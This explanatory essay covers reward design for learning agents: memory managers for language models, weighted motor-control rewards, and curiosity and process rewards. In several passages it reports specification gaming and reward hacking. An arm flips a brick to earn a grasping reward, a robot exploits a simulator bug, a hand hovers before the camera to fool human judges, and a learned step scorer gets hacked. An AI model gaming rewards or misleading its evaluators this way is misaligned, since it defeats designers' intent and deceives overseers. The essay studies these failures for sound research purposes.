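Here the agent stores the entry at step t and reads it at step t′, and w_t is the share of its attention that goes to that entry. The constant α was 0.9 in one of the experiments. With that value, if the estimated return is 10 and half the attention goes to one entry, the step that produced the entry gets an extra 4.5 points. Discounting would leave 0.066 after 500 steps. The algorithm skips very recent entries because ordinary learning can handle them.

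With this change, the agent learned to search for the square. In another task, it could find out which of three objects would be valuable later only by touching them. It usually touched all three, while the same agent without the change touched about one.

The method needs some luck at the start. In a task where the agent has to pick up a key and use it much later, the pickup gets credit only after the agent has picked up the key by accident and learned to recall doing so when it reaches the door. The method also assigns credit based on which memories the agent attends to, and these may not be of what caused the reward. If the agent happens to read an irrelevant entry before a reward, it gets credit for whatever it was doing when it stored that entry. Hung and colleagues tested for this on tasks without long delays, and the agent generally did as well as the same agent without the method,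 but slightly worse on one task.

Neither of these systems has to decide whether the nut allergy is worth storing, because both add an entry to memory at every step.

### Language models that keep notes

Language models have to choose what to keep before its use is known. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so engineers often give it a store of written notes. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from hand-made rules for managing these notes to models that learn to manage them through reinforcement learning.

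*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models separately, one to manage notes and the other to answer questions using them. For each new fact, the manager adds a note, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing. In one conversation, a man who had adopted a dog called Buddy said he had adopted another called Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the note about Buddy. The trained manager updated the note to include both dogs.

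The manager is rewarded only if the answering model then gives exactly the expected answer. It gets this reward almost immediately, because the researchers prepare a set of notes from earlier in the conversation, give the manager one new turn, and ask a question linked to that turn. They can do this because the data set shows which turn each question depends on. When the owner mentions the allergy, the kitchen robot's designer has no record of what will later depend on it.

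Training on linked turns may also give the manager too little practice at ignoring things. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) rebuilt the manager with a stronger language model but without reinforcement learning, and ran it on 1,400 conversation sessions. The manager left the notes unchanged in 89.3% of its 65,411 operations.

The training used only 152 questions. Yan and colleagues tested the system on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, and had another language model judge the answers. With a small Llama model, the system scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for Mem0, an earlier system without such training. But a version trained to copy GPT-5's operations and answers scored 58.8. With a small Qwen model, the version trained with reward scored 61.5 and the version trained by imitation scored 61.1. Most of the improvement over Mem0 therefore didn't require learning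 from reward, at least by this measure.

The results also show how much the two modules depend on each other. Training the answering model raised its score by 5.05 points with a weaker manager and by 15.76 points with a stronger one. A designer who tested the answering model with poor notes would have greatly underestimated the benefit of training it.

### Rewarding the notes as well as the answers

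In *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025), the manager waits longer for its reward. It reads a whole sequence of text, often in about ten pieces, and updates its notes after each one. A fixed system then uses the notes to answer questions. Every step receives the same score for correct answers, so the score doesn't show which note helped. *Mem-α* therefore adds three local rewards for commands that run without errors, short notes, and operations that a second language model judges valid.

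On SQuAD, a set of factual questions about documents, training raised the score from 0.338 to 0.786. But the notes also grew from about 3,300 tokens to 10,100, nearly the length of the original text, which was about 10,600. The model had mainly learned to keep nearly everything, and a simple search of the original text scored almost as high, at 0.762. On book chapters, the model did learn to select. It kept 2,200 of about 15,400 tokens and scored 0.187, while a model that received the text directly scored 0.052.

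*MemAgent* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to memorise. In a test by Wang and colleagues, it kept fewer than 800 tokens of notes on the SQuAD documents and scored 0.091. They asked the questions only after it had read everything, so its notes could easily miss the answers. The test may not show MemAgent at its best, because a rival team ran it.

Wang and colleagues also varied the weights of two of the local rewards. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the length of the notes in thousands of tokens. In NLU, the middle task, the model has to sort sentences into 68 categories using labelled examples from its notes.

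| Weight on short notes | Weight on valid operations | SQuAD | NLU | Book chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.701 (9.2) | 0.542 (3.5) | 0.183 (4.9) |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.817 (9.7) | 0.629 (5.4) | 0.183 (4.5) |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.786 (10.1) | 0.658 (6.5) | 0.187 (2.2) |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.822 (9.8) | 0.176 (0.8) | 0.193 (3.0) |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.691 (8.8) | 0.405 (1.4) | 0.201 (1.5) |

A stronger reward for short notes severely hurt performance on NLU, where any labelled example might be needed later, but did no harm on book chapters, where the task requires a summary. No single weight suits both tasks, and the manager isn't given the questions in advance.

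Oddly, the shorter NLU notes in the fourth row seem to score worse even on the reward used to train them. The original text is about 6,100 tokens long, so cutting the notes from 6,500 tokens to 800 gains roughly 0.2 × 5,700/6,100 = 0.19 points for compression but loses 0.48 points for accuracy, which is a net loss unless the other two rewards made up the difference. Training probably settled on short notes anyway because any deletion makes the notes shorter, while its effect on the answers is much harder to trace. Chance probably matters too, since a weight of 0.4 did less damage than 0.2.

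The reward for valid operations, which comes from the second language model's judgment of each operation, is more encouraging. Removing it lowered scores on SQuAD and NLU but barely changed them on book chapters. The researchers call the loss catastrophic, which is too strong for the chapters. Still, the reward helped, so a local reward can improve memory without measuring what the notes will be used for.

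*DeltaMem* (2026) compares the updated notes with a generated example of what they should contain. It also rewards the manager for using the right format and for finding the existing notes it needs to change. The manager no longer needs a question to get feedback, but if the generated example leaves out the nut allergy, the manager learns to leave it out too.

*Mem-T* (2026) still bases the reward for memory on the final answer. It points out that writing notes can take hundreds of steps and that any one note is irrelevant to most questions. When an answer succeeds, the method credits the earlier operations that created the notes involved, much as Temporal Value Transport does. A useless note can still earn credit if the system retrieves it alongside a useful one. A difference reward would avoid this, and it is practical here because the system can easily answer the same question again without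 the note.

Fortunate Recall argues for designing the policy instead of learning it, using rules that people can inspect and that work from the first day. Its version of Memory-R1 had no reinforcement learning, so its comparison can't show that such rules beat a trained manager. The paper presents the two approaches as complementary and suggests that designed rules could give a learned manager its starting point or shape its reward.

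### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that memory can matter a great deal even for the strongest models. The benchmark's puzzle games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules by playing and remember what it has found. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with another.

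The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at both settings. At "max", the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and at "high" it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

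Astra could evidently solve nearly all of these games, but it did much worse when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to keep, even though ARC Prize singles out those notes as precise and dense with information. This fits the idea that deciding what to keep is hard even for a model that reasons very well.

The scores can't establish that, however, because the harnesses differ in more than one way. Preserved reasoning may save the model from working out the game again at every move, a benefit that is partly memory and partly saved computation. Nobody outside OpenAI can see the hidden reasoning, so it isn't clear which missing facts, if any, caused the failures. The model may also do better in the second harness because it matches how the model was trained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models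 with their reasoning retained. The same trained model played in both harnesses, so the comparison can't show which reward would teach a model to keep better notes.

That post describes a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing earlier moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the published gain combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

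## Motor control: rewards built from many weighted terms

Sensors can measure a robot arm's position, speed and force at every step, so motor control gets feedback much sooner than memory, where weeks may pass before anyone knows whether a stored note about an allergy matters. Motor control is still harder to reward than this suggests, because no single measurement captures good movement. Designers therefore add several measurements together, and the robot's behaviour depends on how much weight each one has.

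### Partial rewards and the flipped brick

The simplest reward is a point for success. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried this on a simulated robot arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned to lift a brick and to stack one that started in its grip, but it made no progress on the whole task because it almost never succeeded by chance.

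The researchers therefore rewarded the stages along the way.

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Brick stacked | 1 |

With these rewards, the arm learned to grasp the brick but got no further. It learned the whole task only after the reward gained two terms that rose smoothly, one as the hand approached the brick and one as the held brick approached its target. The trained policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

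Before that, the arm learned to turn the brick upside down instead of picking it up, which has become a standard example of specification gaming. The reward term for grasping failed. Popov and colleagues had assumed that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which the arm could raise by flipping the brick without grasping it.

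In another failure, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25 points. A successful attempt to stack it earns nothing for, say, 10 steps and then 1 point for each of the other 90. If the attempt fails and the brick falls out of reach, the arm earns nothing more. Stacking is therefore worth trying only if it works more than 25/90, or 28%, of the time, which is unlikely early in training. These bonuses were not potential-based, so they could change the best policy.

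Real robots need such terms too. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) describes a Sawyer robot that learned to stack Lego in under two hours. Its reward included an extra term for accuracy when the block was nearly in place and another for pressing down to overcome friction. When the researchers put an obstacle in the robot's way, the stacking policy hit it every time.

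### When standing still is the best policy

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, give a typical walking reward for a simulated humanoid:

$$r = \min(v_x, 4) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\|u\|^2 + 0.02$$

Here v_x is the forward speed in metres per second, v_y is the sideways speed, y is the distance from the middle of the track, and u is the list of commands to the motors. The reward increases with forward speed up to 4 m/s. It subtracts a little for speed in any direction, for drifting off the track and for effort, and it adds a small bonus for each step on which the humanoid has not fallen. Their reward for a two-legged walker also has terms for keeping its body upright and at the right height.

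Keeping only the speed and effort terms, with weight w on effort, shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the effort ‖u‖² is 1 when the robot stands and 5 + 5v² when it walks at speed v, since lifting the legs takes effort even at low speed. Each step of walking then gives a reward of v − w(5 + 5v²), and each step of standing gives −w.

| Weight on effort | Best walking speed | Reward for walking | Reward for standing |
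|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 m/s | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.83 m/s | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Raising the weight by 0.02 makes standing still the best policy.

The bonus for staying upright can have a similar effect on a robot that is still learning to walk. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 points plus the bonus for each time step it walks, but falls after 100 steps on average, which ends the attempt. If it stands still, it can last the full 1,000 steps but earns only the bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, walking earns 100 × 0.55 = 55 points and standing earns 50. With a bonus of 0.06, walking earns 56 and standing earns 60. Walking the full 1,000 steps without falling would earn 560, so walking is still the best policy, but a robot that has learned to stand still gets no practice at it.

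Even a designer who chooses sensible weights assumes that the robot will move forward by walking. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually choose weights by trying some, watching what the agent does and adjusting them. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how Sony's designers did this for an agent that played the racing game Gran Turismo. When they rewarded only progress around the track, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, because it could make good progress that way without risking a collision. They then added a reward for passing other cars.

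*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers studied the consequences in a task much simpler than walking. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

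Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 of these rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by true score. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings were 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, its average total score was about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

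This is partly expected, because the discount factor helps determine which behaviour is best. But changing the learning rate, which only controls how quickly the agent adjusts its estimates, gave a correlation of just 0.11. When the researchers compared 107 rewards under four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Thirty experts also had an hour to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. In 16 cases (53%), the submitted reward made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid. One expert's reward gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to stay at the water and drink forever, the equivalent of standing still in this task. When choosing rewards, 83% of the experts rated how good each situation was by itself, while only 30% commented on how the rewards would add up over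 time.

The study also reports that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rewards to their algorithms. Each had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final one when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. Calling this overfitting seems a little harsh, because the experts had to submit a reward and an algorithm together, so it made sense to pick a reward that suited the algorithm, as in the boxes experiment. The old reward becomes a problem when someone later upgrades the arm controller's algorithm without changing it. It is unclear how common such overfitting is in robotics, since Booth and colleagues tested only one toy task.

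### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Driving is a motor control task in which bad weights can kill people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines 10 of them in detail, usually by writing to their authors. It proposes eight sanity checks for a reward.

| Check | Result for the published rewards |
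|---|---|
| Does it reward behaviour that is supposed to help, instead of outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the middle of its lane |
| Does it agree with people about which of two drives is better? | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept only a reasonable risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
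| Does it contain a loophole the agent can learn? | No catastrophic ones, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track even when that was slower |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count; comfort is an example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; penalties for both collisions and repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process did |
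| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Simple arithmetic explains the results on crashing. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway ends with 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car has 0. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even when a crash halfway is certain. The car still has no incentive to crash, because completing the trip earns 100.

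Raising the penalty to 60 corrects the order, since the crash now scores −10. But the reward still favours driving unless the probability p of arriving safely is below the point where

$$100\,p - 10\,(1-p) = 0$$

which gives p = 1/11. The car should set out even if it expects to crash on nine trips out of ten. To make it stay parked whenever the risk of a crash is above 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about a million points. Knox and colleagues calculated the risk each published reward would accept in this way. The most cautious reward would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game and shouldn't be held to this standard. They also ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the figures describe the tasks as written and not how the trained cars drove.

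One argument for small penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty of a million points it quickly learns not to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves. Either approach would let the designer specify the reward she really intends.

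### Simple rewards in difficult terrain

Heess and colleagues suspected that rewards need so much tuning because researchers train agents in environments that are too simple. On a flat floor, many odd ways of moving earn about the same reward, but most of them should fail once there are hurdles and gaps.

They trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a humanoid) on courses that changed with every attempt. The reward was mainly for forward speed, as in the formula above, and had no terms for jumping, crouching or turning. The two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged one learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others. Policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better on slippery or sloping ground than policies trained on flat ground.

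The simple reward was much less reliable for the humanoid, which has the most joints and the body closest to a kitchen robot's. The humanoid often learned gaits that the researchers call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory", and the results depended heavily on the algorithm, the reward, the random starting parameters and the rule for ending an attempt. The researchers still obtained several good humanoid policies for each terrain.

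The method moves much of the design work from the reward to the environment. If every hurdle is tall, the walker never clears one by chance and has nothing to learn from. It learned faster on courses where the hurdles gradually grew taller, so the designer has to choose the heights. The designer's choice of body also affects the behavior. *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) used the same rewards for several simulated robots, and two of them skated instead of walking when passive wheels were attached to their feet. Skating may be a clever solution or a hazard depending on where the robot is used, and the reward doesn't account for the difference.

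### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the tuning. It gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and prompts it to write 16 reward functions as programs. The system trains a robot with each program, scores the results, and returns the best program to GPT-4 with a record of how the value of each term changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. With five rounds per run and five independent runs, the search covers 400 candidate rewards for each task.

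The Eureka paper compares the winning rewards with rewards written by the researchers who created the tasks. It reports that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, which is also 83%. The average improvement was 52%. When GPT-4 saw only the overall score, without the record for each term, performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

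Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the paper says no one had done before. Besides a good reward, this required two stages of training, in which the hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then practised the spin. Without both stages, it couldn't complete a single rotation.

Eureka's search needs a score to identify the best reward. For the 20 two-handed tasks, the score was success or failure, which a simulator can check. The designer still has to define good movement, but can do so with a score that would be too sparse to learn from directly. Eureka is also trial-and-error design on a large scale, and it tests every candidate with the same learning algorithm, so Booth and colleagues' warning about overfitting applies to its rewards too.

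Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what should change, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. The humanoid trained with the revised reward ran a bit more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one with the best automatic score. Its gait was more stable, which the automatic score had not measured.

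Human judges can be misled as well. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand trained on people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Both *ROOT* (2026) and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cite several successors to Eureka in research on model-written rewards. One, REvolve, uses human feedback to guide the search, and another, RF-Agent, organises the search as a tree.

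### Copying recorded movement

A designer who can't define a good gait can still recognise one, so she may prefer to record a person walking and reward the robot for matching the recording. A simple tracking reward is

$$r = \exp\Big(-k \sum_j (q_j - \hat q_j)^2\Big)$$

where q_j is the angle of the robot's joint j, q̂_j is the angle in the recording at the same moment, and k sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns 1. The robot gets feedback at every step, and it can't do well by standing still unless the person in the recording stood still. Tracking would also penalise the humanoid's entertaining gaits, which a reward for speed allows.

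However, a robot can match joint angles closely and still fail at the task. Suppose it copies a person reaching for a glass. Its arm is 70 cm long, its shoulder is 2° off, and every other joint is correct. With k = 2 and angles in radians, the reward is 0.998, but the hand is about 2.4 cm from where it should be, which is enough to knock the glass over. The designer can add a term for the position of the hand and another for the force of the grip, but then she has to choose weights again.

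Recordings can help even if the reward doesn't use them. Popov and colleagues started some of their arm's attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. With a reward for success alone, the arm then learned the task within 1 million steps, compared with just under 10 million for their composite rewards without these starting points. The success reward still failed when some attempts instead started with the brick already in the gripper. The method therefore needed something that could already do most of the task, either a trained controller or a person who could guide the arm.

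Such demonstrations can be expensive, which Ma and colleagues note as a drawback of methods that infer a reward from expert behaviour. They also cover only what someone thought to record. Heess and colleagues mention an earlier humanoid controller that relied on motion capture to learn to walk on flat ground, whereas their own agents met hurdles and gaps for which there were no recordings. A kitchen robot trained to match recordings of people on a dry floor would have no example to follow on a wet one. If the person in the recordings slams the drawers, the robot will also be rewarded for slamming them.

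## Exploration and reasoning: rewarding steps towards a result

A designer can reward a robot arm for matching a recording of good movement, but nobody can record the right way to explore an unfamiliar kitchen or solve a new problem. Exploring, reasoning and practising are useful only because of what they lead to, so the designer has to reward intermediate steps, often before anyone knows whether they will produce a useful result.

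### The songbird problem

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes asks how to design the reward for a young bird that has to learn its song. A fixed circuit in the bird's brain rates how good the song sounds. Using that rating as the reward would discourage the bird from singing when it sings badly and most needs to practise, because it also chooses how to divide its time between singing and looking for food. Suppose the rating runs from 0 to 1 and a day of foraging is worth 0.5. A bird that sings at 0.1 will forage instead and never improve.

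Byrnes first tries rewarding improvement instead. A bird that improves by 0.01 a day then earns only 0.01 for practising, so it still goes foraging, even though a slow learner needs more practice than a fast one. He next considers rewarding the idea "I want to be able to sing well", much as an adult might want to get out of debt. He doubts that most birds can have such a thought, and even if they could, their genes would need a way to find it in the brain and mark it as desirable. The designer could also rewrite the bird's memory of each session to make it seem more rewarding, but Byrnes expects side effects. She could also stop using reinforcement learning to choose the bird's actions, but he thinks the method is too effective to give up.

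His solution is to send different rewards to two parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. If q is the rating, the two rewards could be

$$r_{notes} = q, \qquad r_{practice} = 1 - q$$

With foraging worth 0.5, the bird practises until its song reaches 0.5 and then goes to find food. The designer can make it practise longer by raising the second reward. But the part that decides when to practise then earns more if the song stays bad, so the change works only if that part can't spoil the notes.

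### A bird that plans ahead

The argument assumes that the bird cares mostly about how rewarding today's practice will be. Suppose instead that it adds up future rewards, and that daily practice raises its song from 0 to 1 over 100 days. With the rating as the only reward, the discounted totals are as follows.

| Discount factor per day | Practise every day | Forage every day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 10 |
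| 0.99 | 62.8 | 50 |

At 0.99, the bird practises from the first day, even though practising brings less reward than foraging on each of the first 50 days. One reward is enough to get a bad singer to practise if the bird looks far enough ahead and knows that practice will help.

The rating is still a poor reward for the bird's overall behaviour, because a perfect singer gets a reward of 1 a day for singing and 0.5 for eating, and so never stops to eat. A bird that can plan would do better with a global reward for meals and mates. It would then practise while its song was bad and stop when more practice was no longer worth the time.

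A young songbird can't learn from experience that months of practice will win it a mate, because it grows up only once. It would have to work this out by reasoning or inherit a reward for practising. Barto and colleagues make a similar point about exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort, so the motive is probably built in. The songbird problem is therefore a good argument for giving separate rewards to learners with limited foresight, but it doesn't show that a capable planner needs them.

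### Dopamine in singing finches

Byrnes writes that evolution found exactly this two-signal solution, and cites his earlier post *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, which in turn cites Fee and Goldberg (2011). *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird*, their paper, proposes that a bird's brain computes its own reinforcement signal and uses it to improve the song. But the passage Byrnes quotes explains how the brain could judge each sound at each moment of the song, and doesn't discuss how the bird decides whether to practise. The earlier post has also carried a warning since January 2023 that it contains "important errors", though Byrnes still thinks much of the general picture is right.

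The evidence for the first signal is strong. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in a midbrain region that supplies dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. While zebra finches sang, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable so that it sounded like a mistake. In 17 of the neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, the same neurons fired 77% faster than usual at the moment the distortion would have occurred.

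These neurons seem to compare each syllable with what the bird expected. The researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. An undistorted version raised firing by 67% for the first syllable and by 22% for the second. Playing the same sounds to a bird that wasn't singing had no such effect, so the neurons were not simply responding to an unpleasant noise.

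Most of the error signal goes to Area X, a brain region specialised for song. Gadagkar and colleagues identified 14 neurons that project to Area X, and 13 of them responded to errors. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) measured dopamine in Area X and in an area outside the song system. In finches singing alone, song errors affected dopamine in all 19 recordings from Area X but in only 2 of 9 from the other area. Water rewards affected dopamine in both areas.

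Those birds were adults hearing artificial mistakes. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young males as they learned their songs. They compared each attempt at a syllable with the bird's previous 11 to see which was closer to its adult version. Dopamine in Area X rose after unusually good attempts for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after unusually bad ones for all 25. It also predicted how the song would change over the next few hundred attempts. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes a second research team that also measured dopamine while young birds practised.

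This may look like the reward for improvement that Byrnes rejected, but the ordinary reward produces the same pattern. A learner that receives the rating q and expects the average of its recent ratings learns from the difference:

$$\delta = q - \bar q$$

If recent attempts averaged 0.5, an attempt that scores 0.6 gives +0.1. The bird can use this difference to learn which notes to repeat, but the difference doesn't make practice attractive, because it averages out to about zero over a session.

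Evidence for the second signal is much weaker. The most suggestive result is in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018). Bursts of noise discouraged finches from singing particular syllables but made them prefer a place, while flashes of light made them avoid a place without affecting their syllables. So one bird can learn two kinds of behaviour from different rewards, and the same noise can even have opposite effects on them. But a preference for a noisy place doesn't show that birds practise more because their song is bad.

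*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, a July 2026 preprint by Xiao and Roberts, bears on this indirectly. They used brief pulses of light to suppress dopamine in Area X while adult finches sang. The song got worse in 7 of 10 birds that received the pulses near the beginning or end of the song's repeated phrase, but in only 1 of 7 that received them in the middle. The birds whose songs got worse sang as often as before. This fits the idea that something other than dopamine in Area X determines how much a finch sings. But if these birds had Byrnes's second signal, they should have practised more as their songs got worse. Perhaps only young birds have such a signal, since an adult has normally finished learning.

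In the finch, the reward signal in one part of the brain also changes with the situation. When a female was present, the error signals in Area X fell to less than half their usual strength, and dopamine there rose instead when she called during the male's song. An essay in Asterisk, which argues that the brain uses many training signals, suggests that this keeps the learned song from changing while the male performs. A robot's designer could likewise switch off the penalty for clumsy experiments, or the reward for trying them, while guests are in the kitchen.

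### Curiosity and the noisy television

A finch doesn't need a reward for trying new sounds. According to *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020), a brain area called LMAN varies the song at random, and dopamine reinforces the variations that sound better than expected. Random variation works because feedback on each syllable arrives within about a tenth of a second. A robot that presses buttons at random in an unfamiliar kitchen may never start the dishwasher, so it would get no feedback.

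Researchers therefore give agents a reward for curiosity. In a common version, the agent predicts what it will observe next and earns a reward equal to its prediction error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here s is a description of what the agent observes and ŝ is its prediction. Familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward, so the agent moves on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including many Atari games. The agents often scored well, even though they weren't trained on the game's score. Losing a life usually sends the player back to a part of the game it already knows, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. But when curious agents controlled both sides in the tennis-like game Pong, they learned to keep the rally going instead of trying to win.

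The noisy television is the standard objection to this reward. If a screen shows random static, the agent can never learn to predict it, so the error stays high and the agent has no reason to stop watching. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some still learned to reach it in longer runs.

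Burda and three colleagues tried a different target in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent looks at each new image and predicts the output of a second network, whose parameters are random and never change. Each image has only one right answer, so the agent can learn it even if it couldn't have predicted the image itself. The agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. However, a television could still hold the agent's attention if it kept showing pictures the agent hadn't seen before.

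Another repair is older. Barto and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the idea, from the early 1990s, of rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. If e is the prediction error on a fixed set of observations, the reward for a round of learning is

$$r = e_{before} - e_{after}$$

The agent is rewarded for reducing its error, so it gets no reward from static, where the error never falls. A robot gets rewards from a dishwasher while it is learning how the machine works, and none once it understands the machine. Over many rounds, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so the agent can't earn more by forgetting something and learning it again.

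That protection depends on how the designer rewards and measures improvement. Suppose the measured error on the static varies by chance between 0.9 and 1.1. If the designer rewards each fall and ignores each rise, the agent can earn 0.2 on every second measurement forever, like the bicycle riding in circles. The agent also has to compare the two errors on the same observations. Otherwise it can look at the static, turn to a blank wall, and register a large improvement without learning anything.

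Learning progress also has the weakness that Byrnes found in the reward for a better song. A skill that takes a thousand attempts before the first visible improvement earns no reward during those attempts, just as static earns none. And an agent can make real progress on something useless. If the television shows language courses instead of static, the robot could spend years improving its predictions instead of washing dishes.

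A designer can instead reward particular kinds of exploration known to be useful. The boxes experiment found such a reward by search. Even when the boxes held food from the start, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 points for having a box half open, before it had eaten anything. But opening boxes is useful in every version of that small world, and the designer of a general agent would have to know what is similarly useful in a much larger one.

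### Scoring the steps or the answer

Reasoning also involves trying steps that may lead nowhere, but someone can often check the result. An outcome reward scores only the final answer. A process reward scores each step, usually with a separate network called a process reward model. Suppose a language model is asked how many cups are intact if there are 3 boxes of 8 cups and 4 cups are broken. If it writes "3 × 8 = 26, and 26 − 4 = 20", it gets the right answer because its two mistakes cancel. An outcome reward gives it full marks, while a good process reward penalises both steps.

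*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), provides the best-known evidence for scoring steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a process reward model on the labels. For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model chose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

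DeepSeek reached a different conclusion when it built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). It trained an early version, R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The share of correct answers on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. It also reports that using a learned model to score the steps inevitably led to reward hacking.

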